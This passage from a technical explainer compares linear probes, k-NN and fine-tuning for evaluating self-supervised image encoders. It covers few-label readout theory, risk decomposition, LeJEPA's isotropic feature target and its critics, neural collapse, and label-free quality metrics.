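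Stopping early doesn't help, because v climbs steadily to 0.79 and is further from 1 before that. Fitting a linear probe first does help, because fine-tuning then starts from v = 1, where the error is already zero and the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues prove more general versions of these results for linear networks with good pre-trained features and training data that don't cover every direction. They also show why fine-tuning usually does better on familiar data. If the pre-trained features are slightly wrong, no head can fit the training examples exactly, but fine-tuning can correct the features.

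They then tested real encoders, mostly ResNet-50s, on six training sets and ten shifted test sets. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Test data | Fine-tuned | Linear probe | Probe first, then fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind as training, average of 6 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted, average of 10 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 (a close replica) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
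| CIFAR-10 → STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images, North America → Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

The linear probe was more accurate than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. Fine-tuning was more accurate on the two that closely imitate the original test data, which fits the theory. Excluding the sketches reduces the probe's average lead on shifted data from 6.9 points to 5.0. Fine-tuning was also less accurate than the probe on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), so distortion under shift may not fully explain the probe's lead there.

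Kumar and colleagues ran two further checks on the mechanism. When they used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and when to stop, fine-tuning still reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the probe. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the two-number example the features of (0, 1) don't move at all. Starting fine-tuning from a fitted probe reduced both distances about twentyfold, which is stronger support for the mechanism.

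The probe's advantage on shifted data depends on good features. With MoCo v1, an older and weaker encoder, fine-tuning could beat the probe on shifted data as well. Later encoders have better features, so the advantage should persist, but a direct test needs both methods on the same shifted images. *DINOv2* (2023), for example, reports linear probes on shifted versions of ImageNet and fine-tuned accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, so its results don't provide that test.

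### Encoders from 2023 to 2026

The gap between linear and fine-tuned accuracy has become much smaller for the best encoders. DINOv2's largest network, ViT-g, scored 83.5% with k-NN, 86.5% with a linear probe and 88.5% after fine-tuning. In the same tests, MAE's ViT-H scored 49.4% with k-NN and 76.6% with a linear probe, while He and colleagues had earlier reported 86.9% after fine-tuning. A linear probe on DINOv2 features therefore nearly matches a fine-tuned MAE, although DINOv2 used a larger network and about 142 million pre-training images, compared with MAE's 1.28 million.

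*DINOv2* gives k-NN and linear scores for 16 encoders, and the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.94. This supports the close agreement that Marks and colleagues found and extends it to larger networks and more varied training data. Most of the disagreement comes from one encoder, an iBOT model trained on a larger version of ImageNet. It ranked 15th by k-NN and 10th by linear probe.

DINOv3's largest network has 7 billion weights and reaches 88.4% on ImageNet with a linear probe, close to the 88.9% that DINOv2 reached after fine-tuning on high-resolution images. The DINOv3 paper concludes that strong performance no longer requires fine-tuning. That is reasonable for ImageNet, where accuracy has little room to improve, but a linear probe can still understate an encoder's quality on other tasks. On ADE20K, DINOv2's ViT-g scored 49.0 with a linear layer and 60.2 with a large segmentation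 network on the same frozen encoder.

These encoders also blur the old division between masking and matching, since iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3 do both. When the developers of DINOv2 removed the masked part of the training, ImageNet linear accuracy fell by only 0.5 points and the ADE20K score by 2.9. CODI, from October 2026, connects the two parts more closely by mixing a little of the whole-image target into the target for each hidden patch. Dai and colleagues report all three kinds of ImageNet score for it and three older encoders:

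| Encoder | ViT-S: k-NN / linear / fine-tuned | ViT-B: k-NN / linear / fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MoCo v3 | 32.2 / 54.8 / 81.4 | 71.3 / 60.8 / 83.2 |
| DINO | 74.4 / 76.0 / 82.0 | 76.1 / 77.8 / 83.6 |
| iBOT | 75.1 / 77.0 / 82.3 | 77.0 / 79.2 / 84.0 |
| CODI | 77.1 / 78.3 / 82.7 | 79.2 / 81.2 / 84.3 |

All three tests rank the networks in the same order at both model sizes, but the gaps between networks differ greatly from test to test. For ViT-S, CODI leads MoCo v3 by 44.9 points with k-NN and by 1.3 after fine-tuning. Some of the readout gap is an artefact. MoCo v3's linear score of 60.8% for ViT-B is 15.9 points below the score in its original paper, and a recipe that doesn't suit the scale of its features would explain this. CODI also divides each image into 256 patches, while the others use 196, and this may account for part of its lead.

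The perfect agreement also depends on which encoders are in the table. Dai and colleagues tested MAE's ViT-B with readouts but did not fine-tune it. It scored 18.4% with k-NN and 39.2% with a linear probe, which would put it last. But He and colleagues reached 83.6% by fine-tuning it, which would put it level with DINO and ahead of MoCo v3.

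## Which arrangements of features suit simple readouts, with many labels and with few?

Most of the rankings so far came from readouts fitted to all 1.28 million ImageNet labels. With five or ten labels per class, the rankings can change, because some arrangements of features make it much easier than others for a readout to estimate its class averages or weights from so little data.

### Prototypes from a handful of examples

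The prototype readout is the easiest to analyse. Suppose two classes have variance 1 in every direction of a d-dimensional feature space, and their true averages are a distance Δ apart. With m labelled examples of each class, the estimated averages differ from the true ones by random errors e_a and e_b, each with variance 1/m in every direction.

Take a new input from class a. Let D be the vector from b's true average to a's, and let ξ be the input's own deviation from a's true average. The readout is right if the input is nearer to a's estimated average, which means that this margin is positive:

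‖D + ξ − e_b‖² − ‖ξ − e_a‖².

The margin averages Δ², and its variance has three parts:

- 4Δ²(1 + 1/m), because the input and b's estimated average both vary along the line between the classes
- 8d/m, because the input's deviation overlaps by chance with the two errors, a little in every dimension
- 4d/m², because the lengths of the two errors vary

In many dimensions the margin is roughly Gaussian, so

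accuracy ≈ Φ(Δ² / √(4Δ²(1 + 1/m) + 8d/m + 4d/m²)),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. For Δ = 4 this gives:

| Labelled examples per class | 50 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72% | 56% |
| 10 | 93% | 70% |
| 100 | 97% | 91% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 98% |

With enough labels, the two feature spaces perform equally well, but ten labels per class give most of the eventual improvement in one and less than half of it in the other. In 1,000 dimensions, it takes 125 examples per class to reduce the 8d/m term to 4Δ², the variance that remains however many labels there are.

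Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed a more general theory of this kind, in which each class can have a different spread in each direction. They tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 1,000 other categories that the network had never seen, such as coatis and numbats. For every pair of new categories, they fitted a prototype readout to a few images of each. Accuracy was 92.0% with one image per category and 98.6% with five. With five images, the same readout averaged 56% on features from an untrained copy of the network and 66% on raw pixels, where chance is 50%. The theory predicted the errors for individual pairs well.

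These are accuracies for choosing between two categories, most of which look nothing alike, so they say little about choosing among 1,000.

The theory also explains why errors can fall mostly on one class of a pair. With one example of each flower, the readout recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos when choosing between the two. The average of a few examples from a widely scattered class tends to lie far from that class's true average, and therefore far from new inputs in the class. In the margin above, this changes the mean from Δ² to Δ² + (R_b² − R_a²)/m, where R² is a class's total variance. Inputs from the more scattered class are therefore misclassified more often, but this effect disappears as m grows.

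### Do extra dimensions help or hurt?

Extra dimensions lower accuracy in the table, while Sorscher and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional classes are easier to learn from few examples. Both results are right because they hold different quantities fixed. In the table, each extra dimension adds noise while the distance between the classes stays at 4. In the theory, the ratio of distance to spread stays constant. If the 50-dimensional classes grew to 1,000 dimensions with the same ratio, Δ would rise from 4 to about 17.9, and accuracy with one example per class would rise from 72% to 99.6%. The chance overlaps still grow with the number of dimensions, but the signal grows faster.

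Their short formula keeps only the dominant terms. For the classes above, it has 4d/m instead of 8d/m + 4d/m², so it gives 77% rather than 70% for ten examples in 1,000 dimensions.

The number of dimensions here means the effective number, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are a class's variances along its principal directions. It is often much smaller than the number of features, and it determines how much a readout loses by using only some of them. With M features chosen at random and D effective dimensions, the number inside Φ is divided by √(1 + D/M). For 200 features and 50 effective dimensions, this reduces it by about 11%.

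Sorscher and colleagues found that, within trained networks, the early layers improved few-label accuracy mainly by spreading each class over more dimensions, and the last few mainly by moving the class averages apart. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied the same theory to brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*. They found that differences in accuracy across the human visual cortex followed the distance between class averages, whereas differences across most network layers followed the number of dimensions.

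### More features than labels

A linear probe has a problem with few labels that prototypes avoid. Suppose it has 20 labelled examples with 1,000 features each. Unless some of the feature vectors are linear combinations of others, some weights will fit all 20 labels exactly, even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore uninformative, and the infinitely many weight vectors that achieve it give different predictions for new inputs.

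The result depends on which of the weight vectors that fit the labels the fitting procedure reaches, and a least-squares probe that starts from zero reaches the shortest. With far fewer labels than features, the examples' deviations from their class averages are nearly at right angles to one another, so each example counts about equally and the weights come out close to the difference between the class averages. The probe then behaves much like a prototype readout, which fits the finding of Sorscher and colleagues that other common decision rules did no better than prototypes with very few labels.

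The worst case is when there are about as many labels as features. An exact fit is then only just possible, and it usually needs enormous weights that mostly fit noise. Once the number of labels n exceeds d, a least-squares probe without a penalty has the same approximate accuracy as the prototype readout on the round classes above, except that the number inside Φ is multiplied by √(1 − d/n). With 1,000 features and Δ = 4:

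| Total labels | Prototype readout | Least-squares probe, no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,100 | 96% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 97% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 97% |

A strong penalty on the probe's weights removes much of this loss by pushing the probe back towards the class averages. When classes are stretched, unlike the round ones here, the probe's ability to reweight directions helps once there are enough labels to learn the weights.

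### Splitting a probe's error into four

A probe that scores badly may have poor features or too few labels. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, separate these causes by fitting and testing probes on different parts of ImageNet. They measure four error rates, each usually higher than the one before:

1. The training error of a supervised network with the same architecture.
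2. The training error of a linear probe on the self-supervised encoder.
3. The probe's error on images that the encoder trained on but the probe did not.
4. The probe's error on ordinary test images, which neither has seen.

The first error rate is the approximation error, which comes from the limits of the architecture. The increase from the first rate to the second is the usability error, which arises because the class information isn't in a form that a linear probe can use. The increase from the second to the third is the probe's generalisation error, and the increase from the third to the fourth is the encoder's. If the four rates were 1%, 15%, 24% and 25%, the four errors would be 1, 14, 9 and 1 percentage points.

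Two extreme encoders show why usability and probe generalisation tend to trade off. If an encoder gives every image the same features, a probe can learn nothing, but it does equally badly on training and test images, so all its error is usability error. If an encoder gives every training image a feature of its own, a probe can fit any labels perfectly but learns nothing about new images.

Dubois and colleagues applied the split to 169 self-supervised encoders. Among the best encoders of each year, poor usability was the largest source of error in 2016, but usability improved steadily until 2019. Since then the largest source has been probe generalisation, even when the probe is trained on all of ImageNet's labels. The architecture and the encoder's own generalisation contributed little.

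The best encoder changes with the balance between the two larger parts. A wide ResNet-50 trained with SwAV, a clustering method, reached 76% with all the labels and 37% with three per class. A large vision transformer trained with MSN, which matches masked images to whole ones, reached 74% and 63%. Dubois and colleagues grouped the encoders into five categories by architecture and training data. In every category, the best encoder with all the labels was different from the best with three per class.

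The number of features accounts for part of this. More features gave lower usability error and higher probe generalisation error, and one can change their number without retraining the encoder:

| Encoder | Features | All labels | 1% of labels | 3 per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUGS, small transformer | 1,536 | 77.3 | 62.9 | 49.6 |
| MUGS, small transformer | 384 | 77.0 | 66.6 | 57.9 |
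| OpenCLIP, huge transformer | 1,280 | 84.4 | 75.8 | 63.7 |
| OpenCLIP, huge transformer | 1,024 | 84.3 | 76.5 | 65.5 |

Three labels for each of 1,000 classes make 3,000 labels, only about twice the 1,536 features in the first row. Cutting the features to 384 lowered accuracy by 0.3 points with all the labels but raised it by 8.3 points with three per class. The number of features was changed by reading different layers, which could explain some of the gain, but the OpenCLIP results also suggest that having fewer features helps when labels are scarce.

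Some choices avoid this trade-off. Vision transformers had lower probe generalisation error than ResNets and no worse usability, and training on more crops of each image improved usability and often generalisation. These are mostly comparisons between published encoders that differ in many ways, so they are weaker evidence than the table. The method also needs probe data from the encoder's training set, so it can't be used for most new tasks.

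### A target for unknown tasks

An encoder's developers rarely know which tasks people will use it for. Balestriero and LeCun argue that if nothing is known about the task, the best distribution of features is an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud that is densest in the middle. Their training method, LeJEPA, has one term that pulls together the features of different views of an image. A second term, SIGReg, projects each batch of features onto random directions and penalises any departure from a standard bell curve.

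For the same total feature variance, the fitted weights of a least-squares probe without a penalty vary more when the features are stretched than when they are isotropic. The variance of the weights is proportional to Σ 1/λₖ, where λₖ is the variance of the features along direction k. With two directions of variance 9 and 0.25, the sum is 4.11. If both directions had the average variance, 4.625, it would be 0.43.

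That lemma concerns the weights, not the predictions. New weights can undo any stretching of the features, so when there are enough labels to determine those weights, the lemma gives no reason to expect isotropic features to score higher.

The result for penalised probes does affect predictions. With 100 examples and a penalty of λ = 100, the probe recovers on average 90% of the correct weight along the wide direction and 20% along the narrow one. With isotropic features, it recovers 82% along both. Isotropy therefore helps the probe if the task depends on the narrow direction, but hurts it somewhat if the task depends on the wide one.

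For k-NN, Balestriero and LeCun analyse a version that averages the labels of all stored examples within a fixed radius r. Suppose the features are denser to the right of an input than to the left. More of its neighbours then lie to the right, and if the correct label also rises in that direction, their average is too high. In one dimension, the bias from this is about r²/3 times the slope of the label times the relative slope of the density. In d dimensions, the part of the average squared bias that depends on the shape of the distribution is

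r⁴τ²J / (d + 2)²,

where τ² measures how steeply the labels vary and J is the average of ‖∇ log p(z)‖², the squared relative slope of the density p. Among all distributions with a given total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the lowest J. For Gaussian features J equals Σ 1/λₖ, so the stretched and round examples again give 4.11 and 0.43. A similar bound, also containing J, covers kernel readouts, in which a neighbour's influence fades smoothly with distance.

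*MM-LeJEPA* (Bai, Gong and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem's assumptions about tasks: the label is a smooth function of the features, and its slope is equally likely to point in any direction and equally steep on average everywhere. The theorem covers only bias, for small neighbourhoods, and leaves out the noise from having few labels. Classification often breaks the smoothness assumption in a helpful way, since labels change abruptly between classes and hardly at all within them. An encoder that leaves gaps between classes puts those changes where there are no inputs, but a Gaussian cloud has no gaps.

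Knowing even a little about the tasks changes the best distribution. Bai and colleagues consider encoders for paired sound and video. A dog's bark is both heard and seen, so for some tasks a readout can get the same content from either half of the features. In their version of the argument, the best sound and video features are each isotropic but correlated with each other. LeJEPA's target would penalise that correlation.

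### Objections to the Gaussian target

In *SPHERE-JEPA*, Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026) judge a distribution by the most harmful task in a broad class, and let the neighbourhood grow wherever examples are sparse, as it does in ordinary k-NN. For any smooth distribution that covers the whole space, including a Gaussian, the worst-case bias then grows without limit. On a sphere, an even spread is best. They therefore trained encoders towards an even spread over a sphere and compared them with LeJEPA:

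| Training data and encoder | k-NN, Gaussian → sphere | Linear probe, Gaussian → sphere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 50.4 → 50.4 | 59.2 → 61.0 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | 67.4 → 69.0 | 70.7 → 71.9 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 67.6 → 65.7 | 72.5 → 71.2 |
| Galaxy10, ResNet-50 | 70.6 → 68.7 | 75.0 → 72.1 |

The sphere did much better at finding images of the same texture by distance (91.8 against 85.5 in mean average precision), which is the kind of task the theory covers. The classification results are mixed, and the ImageNet row, from a single training run of each method, shows no k-NN gain. One reason may be that both methods shape the output of extra layers that researchers discard after training, while the readouts use the features before those layers, where the theorem need not hold.

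Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that LeJEPA justifies isotropy only for the worst case, and that natural tasks have structure that can favour stretched features. They also show that SIGReg doesn't enforce the isotropy it targets. They constructed batches of 256 feature vectors with 64 entries each, confined the vectors to 48 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimise the SIGReg penalty. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted every batch as isotropic. It still accepted 90% of batches when they confined the vectors to 32 dimensions.

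Larger batches helped the test reject the batches, but more random projections didn't. If the vectors occupy r of d dimensions, their spread varies across projections with variance 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), about 0.010 for r = 48. In a batch of 256, sampling noise has a variance of about 2/256, or 0.008, so it is hard to distinguish from the variation across projections. With 1,024 vectors, the noise variance falls to 0.002, and the test rejected the batches.

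Their other objection concerns the lengths of the feature vectors. In an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction are independent. But LeJEPA also pulls together the views of each image, and the loss from disagreement between views grows with the square of the vector's length. Suppose a clear image has a view disagreement of 0.1 and an ambiguous one has 0.4, and one vector must have length 1 and the other length 2. If the ambiguous image gets the long vector, the total loss is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.7. If the clear image gets it, the loss is 0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Training therefore favours short vectors for ambiguous images, and Das and Chaudhari found this pattern in encoders trained with SIGReg.

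They replaced SIGReg with a regulariser that controls lengths and directions separately, with an optional term for their independence. These are linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet-100, averaged over three runs:

| Regulariser | Accuracy | Dependence between length and direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIGReg | 78.9 | 86.8 |
| New, with independence term | 80.0 | 18.7 |
| New, without it | 81.0 | 114.7 |

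The new regulariser gained 1.1 points while bringing the features closer to the Gaussian target, and dropping the independence condition gained another 1.0. Only the second gain is evidence against the target itself. The paper's title also goes further than the experiment supports if "isotropic" means equal variance in every direction. Das and Chaudhari dropped the Gaussian shape, but they prove that vectors meeting their two remaining conditions still have nearly equal mean squares in all directions, within 12.5% of 1 for 256 dimensions.

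It is unclear how much the target matters in practice. A refined version of their method reached 76.7% linear-probe accuracy with a mid-sized transformer and 400 passes through ImageNet. DINO and iBOT, which have no such target, reached 78.2% and 79.8% in the same comparison.

### Features that fit the training classes too well

Neural collapse, in which each training class shrinks to a single point, is close to the opposite of a round cloud. It is ideal for the training classes, because the noise terms in the prototype calculation vanish and one label per class is enough. Accuracy on new tasks suffers if training removed the variation that distinguishes the new classes.

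By the same calculation, two new classes at a distance of 4 in 50 dimensions can be told apart with 93% accuracy using ten labels each. If training halves that distance without changing the other variation, accuracy falls to 70%, and unlimited labels would raise it only to 84%.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, observed such a trade-off by changing only the training loss. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each, and fitted readouts for eight other datasets. Softmax is the usual classification loss. Label smoothing asks for slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, and cosine softmax scores classes by angle alone. Here are four of the losses:

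| Loss | ImageNet, own head | Cars, linear | Cars, k-NN | Cars, fine-tuned | Pets, k-NN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 77.0 | 60.3 | 28.9 | 91.3 | 88.8 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 54.8 | 27.3 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 36.7 | 19.0 | 91.3 | 87.0 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 91.4 | 84.7 → 82.6 |

(The last cell gives the linear score and then the k-NN score, because squared error was the only loss that did much worse on Pets with both readouts.)

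Every loss function except squared error gave significantly higher accuracy than softmax on ImageNet, but softmax gave the best frozen features for most of the other datasets. Cosine softmax was 0.9 points more accurate than softmax on ImageNet, but its linear probe was 23.6 points less accurate on cars. After fine-tuning, the differences on cars nearly disappeared, and average accuracy across the eight datasets ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4%.

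Kornblith and colleagues found that the losses produced similar features in all but roughly the last third of the network. The losses that beat softmax on ImageNet also separated the classes more, with less variation within each class. Fine-tuning removes most of the difference because it can rebuild the last layers.

The Pets dataset is an exception, with five of the eight alternative losses beating softmax by about two points or more under k-NN. It consists of cat and dog breeds, and many ImageNet classes are also dog breeds, so tighter training classes probably help on Pets for the same reason they help on ImageNet.

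Across different architectures, Sorscher and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and few-label accuracy on new categories, so better classifiers don't generally have worse features. A better architecture can improve the features for both old and new classes, whereas these losses slightly improved accuracy on the old classes by discarding variation that the new ones needed. Hui and colleagues' earlier finding that more collapse went with worse results on new tasks is consistent with the effect of these losses.

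### Can one measure a good arrangement without labels?

If spread-out features are better for unknown tasks, a measure of spread should predict readout scores without any labels. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested this on 260 image encoders and six datasets. Three of their measures cover the main ideas:

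- NE Sum is the total variance divided by the variance along the widest direction. For variances of 9 and 0.25 it is 1.03, and for two equal variances it is 2.
- Self-Cluster scales all vectors to the same length and measures how far they are from an even spread over a sphere. It is 0 for an even spread and 1 if all the vectors coincide.
- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions one can move in locally while staying among the data. It uses the ratio of the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours.

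The table gives rank correlations with the accuracy of a least-squares probe, for 32 self-supervised encoders and for 209 supervised ones. If spread-out features help the probe, NE Sum should correlate positively with its accuracy and Self-Cluster negatively.

| Dataset | NE Sum | Self-Cluster | Intrinsic dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.66 / 0.12 | −0.81 / −0.03 | −0.69 / −0.56 |
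| ImageNet | 0.43 / 0.08 | −0.73 / −0.11 | −0.46 / −0.59 |
| Food-101 | 0.75 / 0.36 | −0.91 / −0.12 | −0.73 / −0.23 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.89 / 0.29 | −0.89 / −0.02 | −0.88 / −0.66 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.52 / 0.22 | −0.63 / −0.15 | −0.52 / −0.11 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.37 / −0.28 | −0.25 / 0.09 | 0.28 / −0.19 |

Greater feature spread correlates with higher scores on nearly every dataset for self-supervised encoders, but the correlation is weak or absent for supervised ones. Supervised training rewards separating particular classes and has no term that spreads the features out, so differences in spread may have little to do with what these encoders learned.

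Spread could also matter partly because of how the study fitted its probes. It used the same penalty for every encoder, which handicaps features with narrow directions, as in the example with 20% and 90% of the correct weight. A single-nearest-neighbour readout has no penalty, though, and over all 260 encoders Self-Cluster was more closely related to that readout's scores (−0.36 to −0.60) than to the probe's (−0.30 to 0.09). Some of that closer relationship arises because Self-Cluster and the nearest-neighbour readout both depend on the angles between feature vectors.

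Low intrinsic dimension was the most consistent sign of a good encoder. Across all encoders, intrinsic dimension correlated negatively with probe accuracy on all six datasets, from −0.18 to −0.76. Features can have low intrinsic dimension and still be widely spread. Points around a circle, for example, vary equally in two directions but locally form a line, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. The result is harder to reconcile with a Gaussian target, because an isotropic Gaussian in 256 dimensions is also 256-dimensional locally. The better encoders seem to have features that extend in many directions overall but vary in few directions around any one image. That should help k-NN in particular, since fewer local directions mean closer neighbours for the same number of labels.

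None of these measures is reliable enough to choose an encoder. Among ResNets, intrinsic dimension was significantly related to probe accuracy on only two of the six datasets. Its strongest overall correlation was −0.76, weaker than the 0.94 to 0.99 between k-NN and linear rankings on ImageNet. A k-NN readout is therefore a safer guide when some labels are available.
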